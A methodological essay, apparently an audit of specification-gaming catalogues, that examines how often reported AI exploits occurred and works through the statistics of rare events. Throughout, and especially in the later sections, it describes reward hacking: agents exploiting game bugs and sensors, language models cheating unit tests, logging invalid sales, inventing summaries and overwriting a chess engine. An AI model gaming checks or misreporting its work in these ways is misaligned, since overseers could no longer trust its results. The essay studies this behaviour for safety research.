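The flipped Lego brick is another case where the reported number of runs comes from different experiments. Popov and colleagues trained ten agents for each condition in their later experiments, but they list the flip among the failures they encountered "while designing the reward function components". The paper's other numbers don't work as denominators either, since each test of an agent lasted 10 episodes and the final success rates come from 1,000 trials of trained agents.

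Ha and Schmidhuber write that they noticed the fireball trick "in our initial experiments", but the quotation in *Specification Gaming Examples* starts just after those words. A reader of the list could easily assume that the trick came from the runs behind the published scores. The outcome has a query because the "initial experiments" could still be part of what the paper reports.

### Fifty-one treasure rooms

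The best count in the audit comes from Go-Explore, an algorithm that archives the game situations it reaches, repeatedly returns to one of them, and explores from there with random actions. Each level of Montezuma's Revenge ends in a treasure room, and the game normally moves the player on after a while. A particular sequence of actions keeps the player there indefinitely, while gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing.

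Ecoffet and colleagues ran the exploration phase 100 times. The algorithm solved the first level in 57 runs, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring sequence of actions used the bug.

The exploit appeared in 51 percent of all 100 runs and 89 percent of the 57 runs that solved the level. The first figure measures how often running the algorithm produces the exploit, and the second measures how often the exploit appears once a run gets far enough to solve the level. The audit uses 100 as the denominator because every run had the same bug available from the start, and it records the 57 in a note. It made the same choice for step-counting.

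The count of 51 runs that found the bug may be slightly too low, since it covers only the best sequence from each run. One of the other six successful runs might have used the bug in a lower-scoring sequence, but that seems unlikely because the bug makes very high scores easy to reach.

With more time, more runs would probably have solved the level and gone on to find the bug. The researchers stopped each run after 1.2 billion frames of the game, while the algorithm was still finding new situations at a steady rate.

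The exploit got in the way of the main result, which is probably why this paper reports a count when so many others don't. In the second phase, a neural network learned from the best sequences of the first, and Ecoffet and colleagues didn't want the bug to inflate the network's scores. They had to identify the sequences that used the bug and filter them out. Because they had already checked every successful run for it, they only needed to add a sentence to report the total.

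The second phase includes five training runs, each of which learned from ten filtered sequences. Someone who reads only that phase might record the exploit as "0 of 5", which would be misleading because the researchers had removed the examples that showed it.

The paper also has a second set of 50 exploration runs, in which the algorithm received extra information, such as the room and level number. These runs spent less time on the bug because the algorithm tended to explore from the highest level it had reached. All of them solved at least seven levels, so each had several chances to use the bug, but the paper doesn't report how many did. The outcome for this condition is "runs stated, exploit not tallied". An entry that gave the 51 of 100 without naming the condition would suggest a single rate for Go-Explore, even though the extra information evidently changed the algorithm's behaviour.

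### One seed out of five

The wall-sensor count is harder to recover. In the task, an agent has to stack two blocks so that one rests against a sensor on the wall, which keeps a door open so the agent can walk through and collect an apple. Gulcehre and colleagues gave their agent, R2D3, 100 human demonstrations of the intended stacking. R2D3 instead learned to press a block against the sensor in a precise way that left the sensor active after contact ended.

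The main text gives the average over five seeds and attributes the trick to "R2D3", which could mean one agent or all five. An appendix plots each seed separately and notes that on this task one seed improved quickly while the rest stayed flat. Since only one agent learned to solve the task, the strategy in the main text must be that agent's, and the count is 1 of 5.

This reasoning works only because just one seed succeeded. Stacking the blocks and fooling the sensor both lead to the same apple, so the reward curves alone don't show which one the agent did. If three seeds had succeeded, a reader would have needed a description or recording of each to know how many had cheated.

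The count of 1 of 5 doesn't quite fit the appendix, which refers to the "agents" that discovered the bug. The plural may be loose wording, or it may include agents from another experiment, which varied how often R2D3 learned from the demonstrations. That experiment had 20 agents on this task, five seeds for each of four settings, and the paper doesn't report how many of them used the trick. The 1 of 5 therefore applies only to the main experiment.

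Gulcehre and colleagues later fixed the bug and confirmed that the agent could learn to stack properly, but they did not say how many seeds they used for this check. They kept the runs with the bug as their main result and described the repaired version in an appendix. If they had reported only the final version, as is more common, readers could not have recovered anything about the runs with the bug.

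### Exploits of a learned reward

Ibarz and colleagues describe exploits in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and each has its own entry on the list. Their agents learned from a reward model instead of the game score. The reward model was a neural network trained to predict which of two short clips a person would prefer. In most of these experiments, a program with access to the real score chose between the clips in place of a person.

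In the main experiments, the reward model kept learning while the agent trained, so new comparisons could correct its mistakes. The researchers ran each experiment three times. They then froze the reward model from the best run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In the three games, the new agent found faults in the frozen model, and the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. In Hero, for example, the model rewarded shots that narrowly missed a spider.

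Three numbers in the paper could mislead a coder here:

- The three runs belong to the main experiments, in which the reward model was still learning. Ibarz and colleagues found no persistent exploits in them, only temporary ones.
- The frozen models led to much worse play in three of the nine games. This is a count of games.
- The graphs of the exploits show "only one seed" per game. The caption suggests that there were others, but the paper doesn't give their number or say whether they behaved in the same way.

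Even if the missing number were found, it would need careful interpretation, because agents trained on the same frozen reward model all face the same faults. Ten such agents would show how reliably an agent finds a given fault, but estimating how often reward models have exploitable faults would require ten reward models. A full count should therefore give the number of reward models and the number of agents trained on each.

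The same applies to the fireball game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells how Ha and Schmidhuber first trained networks to imitate the game and then trained a small controller inside the imitation. Repeating only the second stage would test many controllers against the same errors in the imitation.

### Papers still to trace

The audit did not open three other original papers, which are in none of the totals.

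The first paper, by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), describes an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. According to the list, the agent circled the goal because it received a reward for approaching and no penalty for moving away. The researchers may well have corrected the reward before the runs they reported, so the order of events is the main thing to check.

The 2021 paper by Zhang and co-workers is the listed source for a simulated cheetah that spun so fast that it caused a numerical overflow. Its title describes a study of hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training. Researchers in such a study train agents under many different settings, so the runs are not repeats of one experiment. A count would have to cover only the runs with the setting that produced the spinning. The story is credited to a tweet in the list, so it may not appear in the paper.

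The third is *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the source of two entries that each need their own count. One is about a Pong player that fooled its reward model by bouncing the ball back and forth, and the other is about a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Ibarz and colleagues report a separate Pong exploit, in which a fault in the reward model could make it worthwhile to drop the ball and get an easy hit after the restart. Those runs shouldn't be counted in the 2017 Pong entry.

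### Sources without a paper

The table below relies on the list's summaries of the GitHub issue, the Hacker News comment and the videos. These summaries may omit counts that the originals contain.

| Source | What it reports | Information about runs | Where a count might be |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post on the boat race | An agent circled in a lagoon and outscored human players | None | OpenAI's training records |
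| GitHub issue on FetchPush | A simulated arm moved the table instead of sliding a block across it | None in the summary | The issue itself and any replies |
| Tweet about a Roomba | A robot vacuum cleaner learned to drive backwards | None | Its author |
| Hacker News comment | An image classifier inferred labels from where files were stored on a disk | None in the summary | The comment, any replies and its author |
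| Three videos | A creature escaped through the ceiling, another slid on crossed legs, and a hockey player vanished | None in the summaries | Narration and text on the screen |

The boat-race post is the most formal of these sources, but its 20 percent figure compares scores, not runs, and can make the post seem better documented than it is. OpenAI may still have records of the other agents, if there were any.

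FetchPush is a standard simulated task, so other people could have trained agents on it and had the same problem. Their replies to an issue on GitHub, a code-sharing site, would help confirm the problem, but volunteered reports like these would not provide a count of runs.

The Roomba is the only example here that is a physical machine in somebody's home. Its owner could have restarted the training several times, but the battery, the floor and the furniture would have varied along with the network's random settings. A reply from the owner such as "it happened on both attempts" would be worth recording, with a note that the conditions weren't controlled.

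The timing attack appeared in a 2013 comment on an article about how Microsoft ranked its employees. The commenter presumably wanted an example of a measure that rewards the wrong thing, and one success was enough for that. The commenter may no longer remember how many times the algorithm ran.

Two of the list's video links open right at the exploit. The link for the creature with crossed legs starts about 8 minutes into the video, and the one for the hockey game about 24 minutes in. If the narrator gave the number of attempts at the beginning, a coder who followed the link would miss it.

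### Other routes to a count

Appendices are the easiest place to look, as the wall sensor example shows. They often include a separate learning curve for each seed. These curves are most useful when they plot what the agent was rewarded for alongside what the designer wanted. Ibarz and colleagues plot both for their three examples, and the two lines move in opposite directions as the agent learns the exploit. With such a graph for every seed, a reader could count the exploits without watching any games.

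Archived logs, recordings and saved agents are better still, because someone can use them to recover the original *k*, for example by loading each agent and seeing what it does. If Ecoffet and colleagues kept the action sequences from their other 50 runs, the filter they wrote for the first 100 could probably find the bug in those as well. The main weakness of archives is that researchers are more likely to keep the final runs than the faulty ones from before a fix.

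Released code and configuration files can give the number of seeds, but they rarely show what happened in each run. They can also help establish the order of events. If the code's history shows that the reward changed in March and the published runs started in May, the exploit came before those runs.

A letter to the authors may be the only way to recover a count for an exploit that appeared during development. The letter should include questions about how many runs used the faulty version and how many of those somebody inspected. The second number is easy to overlook, but a team that trained 20 agents and watched videos of 3 can't know whether the other 17 cheated. The reply will usually be from memory, and may be rough after several years.

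### What a rerun measures

If none of this works, somebody can repeat the experiment. A rerun produces both numbers, but they apply only to the software used in the new runs. Many exploits depend on small details of a simulator, such as how it rounds numbers or detects collisions, and an update can change these for unrelated reasons.

Results on Half Cheetah, the simulated robot in the spinning story, can depend on the software used. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives the exact version of the physics simulator MuJoCo used for its cheetah experiments and notes that the version mattered when replicating various papers. *MBRL-Lib* (2021), which presents a software library for this kind of research, reports that a new implementation of a standard method scored lower on Half Cheetah than the original code, even after some modifications. A cheetah that runs less well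 might never reach the speed that caused the overflow, so a rerun with the new code could find no spinning even though the original code produced it regularly.

Benchmark rules can also change. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained the Rainbow algorithm under stricter rules than those in the original Rainbow paper, and its median score fell from 4.2 to 2.6 percent of the distance between random play and the human world record. One of the new rules was "sticky actions", under which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one. They also found that some games offered different actions in different versions of the standard Atari software.

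Sticky actions could greatly affect how often runs find the treasure room bug. The bug needs a specific sequence of actions, and Go-Explore found it in a version of the game without random interruptions. If a rerun with sticky actions found the bug in 10 of 100 runs, the original figure of 51 could still be accurate.

A repaired bug is the extreme case, because a rerun will produce no instances of the exploit, however common it used to be. The researcher should first check that the exploit is still possible, for example by replaying a recorded sequence of actions or moving the robot by hand. If the check fails, the new runs cannot be used to estimate the original rate.

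Using the original code, software versions and seeds removes most of these differences, but it may not recreate the original runs. When 256 workers send their experience to one network, the order in which it arrives depends on tiny differences in timing, so two runs with the same seed can diverge. The rerun is then a new sample under nearly the same conditions, which is still good evidence about the original rate.

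Someone checking a claim about agents in 2018 needs the software of 2018, while a designer who wants to know if a current simulator is safe to train in should prefer the current version. The obscene text generator would suit either purpose, because its fault is known exactly. A researcher could reintroduce the two reversed signs, train 20 models and count how many produced fluent obscenities. With a 2019 model, the count would help to show whether the outcome Ziegler and colleagues saw was rare or typical. With a current model, it would answer a different question, since a more capable model might respond differently to the same mistake.

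## What can be concluded with and without a denominator

Tracing the original papers showed that the behavior occurred in 51 of 100 runs for the treasure room, 1 of 5 for the wall sensor and 1 of 50 for step-counting. For most of the other stories, the number of runs is still unknown, so we can conclude only that the behavior occurred at least once.

Let *p* be the chance that a single run produces the exploit. If the runs are independent, all *n* of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

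P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an exploit occurs in 2 percent of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 50 independent runs is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. With 5 runs the chance is about 10 percent, and with 500 it is nearly 100 percent. A reader who knows only that a team saw the exploit therefore can't tell whether it was common or the team did a lot of runs.

### One sighting

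If the reader does know *n*, the same formula also works backwards, from the result to the rates that could plausibly have produced it. The usual tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which *CORE-RL* (2026) uses to estimate how often trained agents fail. For one sighting, the lower limit of the 95 percent interval is the rate at which one or more sightings would have only a 2.5 percent chance:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.025

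The upper limit is the rate at which one sighting or none would have only a 2.5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.025

With a single run, the second equation has no solution and the upper limit is 100 percent.

| Result | Simple rate | Exact 95% interval | Case in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 2.5–100% | None |
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 0.5–72% | Wall sensor |
| 1 of 50 | 2% | 0.05–11% | Step-counting |
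| 51 of 100 | 51% | 41–61% | Treasure room |
| 1 of unknown *n* | Unknown | Anything above 0% | Most entries |

The wall-sensor count is only slightly better than no count, because a reader still can't tell whether the trick is rare or typical. With a count of 1 in 50 runs, a reader can at least rule out that most runs end this way.

A more familiar formula, based on the normal distribution, gives meaningless results for such small numbers. For an exploit seen in 1 of 5 runs, it gives an interval from −15 to 55 percent. For 0 of 5, the interval has zero width, which would mean that five runs were enough to prove the exploit impossible. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites research in emergency medicine that recommends exact intervals for this reason.

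The exact method assumes that the trials are independent and all have the same chance of showing the exploit. Runs of the same code with different seeds normally satisfy these assumptions. The repeated second stages in Aevol share a starting population, so they do not satisfy them if the question is about evolved populations in general. The trials in *CORE-RL* are episodes played by one trained agent, so the interval describes only that agent.

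### No sightings

If none of *n* runs shows the exploit, the lower limit is zero and only the upper limit needs calculating. The convention here is to put the whole 5 percent on one side:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no serious complications. In the published series Eypasch checked, no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel, but the data were still compatible with a risk of up to 4 in 1,000 or up to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

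Eypasch gives the rule for more than 30 cases, though it is still close at 20. Many reinforcement-learning papers use three or five seeds, where the rule is poor:

| Clean runs | Rule of three | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150% | 78% |
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% |

The errors are at least on the cautious side, and the exact formula takes only a few seconds on a calculator. (With the two-sided convention of the earlier table, the limit for five clean runs would be 52 percent.)

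Ruling out a 1 percent rate of some behavior takes 299 trials in which it never occurs, and ruling out a 0.1 percent rate takes about 3,000, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). Those trials are prompts to a finished model, which take far less computing than training runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs of small language models on coding tasks, which covered 33 recipes and used about 9,000 GPU-hours. At the same average computing per run, ruling out a 1 percent rate for one recipe would take about as much computing as the entire data set.

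*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% does not establish that nothing happened unless the reader also knows the number of trials and how the figure was rounded. For example, 0 of 5 and 4 of 1,000 are both 0% when rounded to the nearest whole percent.

### How rare exploits can fill a list

The calculations so far have assumed that the reader is looking at one team's runs, but a collection draws on a whole field. Suppose researchers make 10,000 runs on some task and an exploit appears in 0.1 percent of them. About ten cases arise, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 99.995 percent. If the exploit appeared in half the runs instead, there would be 5,000 cases, but the collection would still list it in one row.

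The repository copy of Krakovna's list has 62 entries. Suppose each came from a separate task with 10,000 runs, a number invented for illustration. If every exploit appeared in 0.1 percent of runs, the chance that all 62 would appear at least once would be 99.7 percent. If every exploit appeared in half the runs, the chance would be nearly 100 percent. The length of the list is therefore almost no evidence of whether the exploits are rare or common. In a task run only 20 times, a 0.1 percent exploit would have a 2 percent chance of appearing, so a story from that task would be some evidence that the exploit isn't very rare. This evidence is weaker, though, because there are a great many little-used tasks and the list includes only those that produced a story.

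The second filter is that people submit what surprises them, and for the digital-evolution collection the organisers then chose again from 90 submissions. If *s* is the chance that somebody reports a given case and *N* is the number of runs in the field, the chance that the exploit reaches the list is roughly

1 − (1 − *ps*)ᴺ

For a given number of runs, an exploit's chance of reaching the list depends only on *ps*, the share of runs in which it appears multiplied by the share of those appearances that get reported. An exploit that appears in 0.1 percent of runs and gets reported half the time has the same chance as one that appears in half the runs and gets reported 0.1 percent of the time. With 10,000 runs, that chance is 99.3 percent. The second case is plausible because researchers stop remarking on an exploit once they expect it.

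Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to classify a side effect as common or rare. The submission form for Krakovna's list also collects voluntary reports.

Selection can distort even a full count. Suppose 200 teams each do 50 runs of the task with the 0.1 percent exploit. About ten teams will see it, nearly all of them once, and each can truthfully report "1 of 50". The other 190 have nothing to submit. A reader of the ten reports would estimate a rate of 2 percent, 20 times too high. A count is much more reliable if the team would have published its result anyway. The 50 populations in the step-counting study come fairly close to meeting that condition, because the researchers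 ran them to study something else, but the result still reached the collection because it was surprising.

### What one sighting is enough for

A defender of the collections can reply that missing run counts are beside the point. One confirmed case proves that a loophole exists, no matter how many other runs don't exploit it. Krakovna's argument from fifty loopholes depends only on their existence.

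The defender can go further and argue that a low count is misleading, because optimisation searches for whatever scores well. The 325 runs by Deng and colleagues contained over 19.3 million attempts at coding problems, or roughly 59,000 per run. If one attempt in 10,000 uses an exploit, and that rate holds throughout, the chance that a run contains the exploit at least once is 99.7 percent. Training can then reward the exploit and make it more frequent. Deng and colleagues saw this happen when models could pass by writing in the answers to the visible tests. Blatant cases were at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass, but they came to dominate training. More attempts per problem could also make this happen sooner. An exploit found in 1 of 50 runs with a weak algorithm might appear in all 50 with a stronger one.

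The severity of a failure also matters. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that for high-stakes risks even one failure can be catastrophic, and that language models in use answer billions of queries a day. In a billion queries, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 1,000 times. Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners to adopt "an adversarial mindset" and look for ways an agent could exploit the setup, especially where safety is critical. A practitioner who follows this advice would fix a known loophole without first asking how often it comes up.

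A single sighting is enough reason to fix a loophole, but other purposes require a count. The claim that a stronger algorithm will find a loophole in every run is a claim about a rate, and testing it requires repeated runs. Deng and colleagues found that models that cheated more before training did not necessarily reach the point where cheating dominated any sooner. They could learn this only by training repeatedly and counting. The need for a count is even greater where a single failure would be a disaster, because the designer has to show that the fix worked.

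### Claims that need a rate

| Claim | Needs a rate? | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| This objective can be gamed | No | One confirmed case |
| Objectives can be gamed in many different ways | No | A varied set of confirmed cases |
| Somebody should close this loophole | Usually not | One case and an idea of the harm |
| One algorithm games the objective more than another | Yes | Full counts for both under the same conditions |
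| The fix worked | Yes | Full counts before and after |
| The exploit will probably appear in the next 50 runs | Yes | A full count from similar runs |
| Gaming is common | Yes | Counts from experiments chosen without regard to outcome |

If closing a loophole means rebuilding a simulator, a team might reasonably tolerate an exploit that spoils one run in a thousand and just discard that run.

Comparing algorithms takes more runs than most papers have. Suppose one algorithm shows an exploit in 1 of 5 runs and another in 3 of 5. If the algorithms did not really differ and the four sightings were distributed at random among the ten runs, the second algorithm would get at least three of them 26 percent of the time. Chance could therefore easily explain the difference between the rates of 20 and 60 percent.

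Deng and colleagues defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts involved cheating. They ran each of eight recipes ten times and repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five. The median onset in one group differed from the median in the other by 24 percent on average, and the correlation between the two groups' rankings of the recipes was 0.67. Five runs per recipe were therefore enough to rank the recipes only roughly.

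Step-counting appeared in 1 of 50 populations, which leaves the chance of seeing it again in another 50 very uncertain. That chance is 2.5 percent if the true rate is at the lower limit of the interval, 64 percent if it is the simple rate of 2 percent, and over 99 percent if it is at the upper limit. None of these estimates would be possible without knowing that the original count came from 50 populations.

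Jones and colleagues had far more to work with. They considered queries that each have their own probability *p*ᵢ of producing a harmful answer, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

which is the earlier formula without the assumption that every trial is alike. They measured these probabilities on a small set of queries and extrapolated the largest ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method works on queries that have never yet produced a failure, but it needs a measured probability for each, which an anecdote doesn't supply.

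### A fix followed by five clean runs

Suppose a researcher rewards simulated creatures for speed, and one falls over instead of walking. The researcher limits the creatures' height, and the exploit does not appear in five new runs. In the published anecdote, the researcher reports that creatures fell over until the height limit solved the problem.

Five clean runs alone give an upper limit of 45 percent on the exploit's rate after the fix. To judge the fix, the reader also needs to know how likely five clean runs would have been if it had done nothing. That probability is (1 − *p*)⁵, where *p* is the rate before the fix.

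| Rate before the fix | Chance of five clean runs if the fix did nothing | Clean runs needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 149 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 80% | 0.03% | 2 |

The same five runs are strong evidence in the last row and almost worthless in the first. The anecdote doesn't give the number of runs before the fix, so the reader can't tell which row applies.

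Now suppose the researcher answers a letter and says that the creature fell over in 1 of 5 runs before the fix and 0 of 5 after it. If the fix made no difference and the researcher had planned both sets of runs in advance, the single fall was equally likely to come in any of the ten runs. It had a 50 percent chance of coming in the first five, so the result is weak evidence that the fix worked. The evidence is even weaker if the researcher stopped to fix the problem as soon as it appeared, because the fall was then certain to come before the fix.

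If the creatures had fallen over in 4 of the first 5 runs, the chance of all four falls landing in those runs would have been only 2.4 percent. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* makes the same point about clinical trials, where a group with no side effects is informative if the other group had a moderate number. In a real comparison, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, penalised a coding model in training whenever a detector suspected cheating. Cheating accounted for 82 percent of passing solutions without the penalty, averaged over 8 runs, and for 3 percent with a strong penalty, averaged over 16. With the weakest penalty it stayed at 81 percent, again averaged over 16 runs, so they could also tell when a fix had failed.

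The rule of three can cause confusion when comparing rates before and after a fix. "20 percent before, up to 60 percent after" compares a best estimate with a pessimistic limit, so the fix seems to have tripled the problem. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods in this way when comparing interventions.

Knowledge of how the fix works often counts for more than five runs. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the height limit removes the exploit completely and a 50 percent chance that it does nothing, and the rate before was 20 percent. After five clean runs, the probability that the fix worked is

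0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵) ≈ 75%

If the earlier rate was 2 percent, the probability rises only from 50 to 53 percent. But a researcher who can show that a creature within the height limit gains almost no speed by falling would start with a probability well above 50 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends including such knowledge openly when an event hasn't yet occurred in the data. The earlier calculation about the shuffled food order is another example.

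All of this assumes that the exploit could have appeared in the five runs and that someone would have noticed it. When a medical study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it and how many patients they followed for how long. For the creatures, the equivalent questions are whether anyone watched all five runs and whether those runs were as long as the original one.

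*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a test of a method for preventing reward hacking, acknowledges that some runs may have been free of hacking only because the agents were too weak to succeed at anything, including cheating. The agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and most results came from a single seed. Similarly, five simulated creatures that lay still for the whole test would not have fallen over, but they would give the researcher no evidence about the height limit.

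## Recording the count in a new entry

A count is much easier to record when an entry is new, because the contributor has the source open, the researchers remember what they did, and their logs probably still exist. Seven fields would cover everything that had to be pieced together years later for this audit.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Unit counted | Training runs, evolutionary runs, rollouts or something else |
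| *n* | The number of units in which the exploit could have appeared |
| *k* | The number in which it did |
| Exploratory or reported | Whether the units come from development or from the published experiments |
| How detected | For example, by watching recordings, reading code or noticing an odd score |
| Why inspected | Whether somebody checked every unit, a random sample or only the suspicious ones |
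| Source of the count | The page or message with the numbers, and any calculation |

Contributors can enter "unknown" in any field. That is better than a blank, which could mean that they found no number or that nobody looked.

The fourth field is for cases like the networks that ignored their food, where the published 100 runs came after the fix. The next two fields help a reader decide how far to trust *k*. Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how AI agents pick up cheating from teammates and used checks that would fill both fields well. A program flagged suspicious code, and language models then read every flagged submission and a random 10 percent of the rest, without knowing which condition each came from. In the first experiment, 78 percent of the program's flags were correct, so a *k* based on the flags alone would have been 28 percent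 too high. Vaid then revised the program, and in the next six experiments at least 99.4 percent of its flags were correct.

### Three filled entries

All three examples are already in *Specification Gaming Examples*. The first two come from the same paper on the Atari game Q\*bert, and the third is the robot vacuum cleaner that drove backwards.

| Field | Q\*bert, blinking platforms | Q\*bert, cliff | Roomba |
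|---|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | Training runs | Training runs | Training runs |
| *n* | 3 | 3, or 18 across all settings | Unknown |
| *k* | 1 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Exploratory or reported | Reported | Reported | Unknown |
| How detected | Very high score, and watching the games | Watching the games | Unknown |
| Why inspected | Researchers scored every run | To compare playing styles | Unknown |
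| Source of the count | Methods and score table; *k* worked out from the scores | Methods | No count in the tweet |

The first entry also has a second count, 8 of 30 test games played by the one network that found the bug.

The audit queried the blinking-platforms count because the three scores appeared to come from separate training runs, but this was unconfirmed. The methods section of *Back to Basics* confirms it. The researchers trained each algorithm three times on each game and tested the final network from each run in 30 games, so the query can be removed.

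The scores also confirm *k*. A single test game scoring about 980,000 points would raise a 30-game average by nearly 33,000. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137, so neither network triggered the bug in its test games.

A contributor could add two more results from the same score table. None of the three runs had found the bug after one hour, when the best average score was 8,000. The rival algorithm didn't find it in any of its three five-hour runs. The count of 1 in 3 therefore applies to one algorithm after five hours of training.

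An entry needs a separate field for the unit being counted, such as test runs or training runs. Inverse's *A.I. Uses Evolutionary Algorithm to Find Previously Unknown Video Game Hack* reports that the system reached the high score in eight of "30 test runs". Someone working from the article could easily enter this as 8 of 30 training runs, when the researchers did only three.

For the cliff trick, in which the agent repeatedly lured an enemy over the edge to gain extra lives, even *n* is debatable. The researchers tried six versions of their algorithm, each with a different number of parents per generation, and ran each version three times, so the trick could have come from any of 18 runs. The trick probably doesn't produce a score as distinctive as a million points, so the averages don't help determine *k*.

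The Roomba entry is still useful because the next person can see that somebody has already read the tweet and that the only remaining step is to write to its author. For *k*, "unknown" is also more useful than "at least 1", which would be true of every story on the list.

### The cost to volunteers

Krakovna spent about 12 minutes on each of the first 50 examples. If finding a count took another 20 minutes, which is a guess, doing so for all 62 entries in the repository copy would take about 21 hours, twice as long as building the original list. Many entries would still be marked "unknown". Nobody should expect a volunteer to do this, and a long form might put people off submitting stories.

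A minimum version needs only two fields:

- **Count:** for example, "1 of 3 training runs", or "unknown"
- **Source of the count:** for example, "methods section and score table"

The first field combines *k*, *n* and the unit. A line of instructions beneath it, such as "Include only runs in which the exploit was possible", would prevent some of the mistakes the fourth field is meant to catch. The short version omits detection and inspection, but a reader who needs that information can consult the source. Both fields should be optional and default to "unknown".

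New entries matter more than old ones for recording the count, because the person submitting a story sometimes knows how many runs there were. In the repository copy, at least seven entries credit one of the researchers behind the work, including David Ha for the fireball game, Peter Vamplew for a line-following robot and Jan Leike for four exploits of learned rewards. A question on the submission form about the number of runs would have taken them a minute or two to answer.

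The benefit would extend beyond the list, because other writers borrow from it. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues refer readers to the list and retell the stories of the vibrating soccer robot and the organisms that played dead, but give no number of runs for either. If the list had given the number of runs as "unknown" beside each story, they could have repeated that.

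### A catalogue that keeps the failed attempts

At least one current catalogue, *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), already lets readers count *k* and *n* without a separate field for either. It contains 331 computer tasks whose automatic tests an AI agent can cheat, and each of its 957 entries pairs one task with one model. Readers can count both numbers because the catalogue includes every attempt from the final stage of testing, even honest solutions and failures.

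| Model | Attempts | Cheated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,462 | 1,119 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,163 | 1,495 | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,664 | 1,018 | 61% |
| **Total** | **6,289** | **3,632** | **58%** |

A catalogue that listed only successful cheats would have had more entries for Claude Opus 4.6 than for GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 cheated in a larger share of its attempts. The shares differ mostly because Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,027 honest solutions and GPT-5.4 produced 151.

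These percentages don't show how often the models cheat in ordinary use. Bercovich and colleagues told the models to look for ways to pass the tests without doing the task. They also began with 1,860 tasks and took only 395 into the final stage, all of which had already produced at least one cheat. They counted attempts by finished models, so the catalogue doesn't show how often training produces a model that cheats.

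### Studies that count attempts

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight tests for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* to measure how often models game a task without being told to. Three of the tests involve code or a command line. In the sales test, a model must log the day's confirmed sales. It is $45,000 short of its quota, and the only valid sale is worth about $30,000, so it can reach the quota only by logging an invalid one. In the data-entry test, one of the articles the model must summarise is an empty file, and the model games the task if it invents a summary. Two of the coding tests include a unit test with a wrong expected answer, so a program that passes every unit test must be wrong.

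Every model tested gamed most of the eight settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Telling models not to use the specific exploit brought the rate close to zero in the sales test but had much less effect in the coding tests.

The meaning of *n* varies even within this suite. Each sales result comes from 100 repeats of one prompt, so it measures how consistently a model games that situation. The coding results come from 80 different problems at each difficulty level, so they cover a wider range of situations.

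Two of the tests have no *k*. In the customer-service test, the model should give every customer a link for rating the conversation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measure how much more often it leaves the link out for rude customers than for friendly ones. If it left the link out in 30 of 100 conversations with rude customers and 10 of 100 with friendly ones (invented figures), the score would be 20 percentage points, but nobody could identify which 20 conversations were exploits. An entry for this test would need both fractions.

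They also compared four models before and after further training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. All four gamed the tests more often after the training, by 32 to 170 percent. Here the unit is closer to a training run, with *k* = 4 and *n* = 4. If such training were equally likely to raise or lower the rate, all four rates would rise one time in 16, so this is fair evidence that the training raises it. But the four developers used different models and methods, so the comparisons aren't repeats of one experiment, and nobody knows whether a second training run at any of the four would produce a similar rise.

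Bondarenko and colleagues told language models to beat a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. Some models overwrote the board or replaced the engine. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36 percent of 123 runs, which must mean 44 runs, since no other count out of 123 rounds to 36 percent. For o3, the text gives a rate of 88 percent without the number of runs, so a reader can't work out the count *k* from it.

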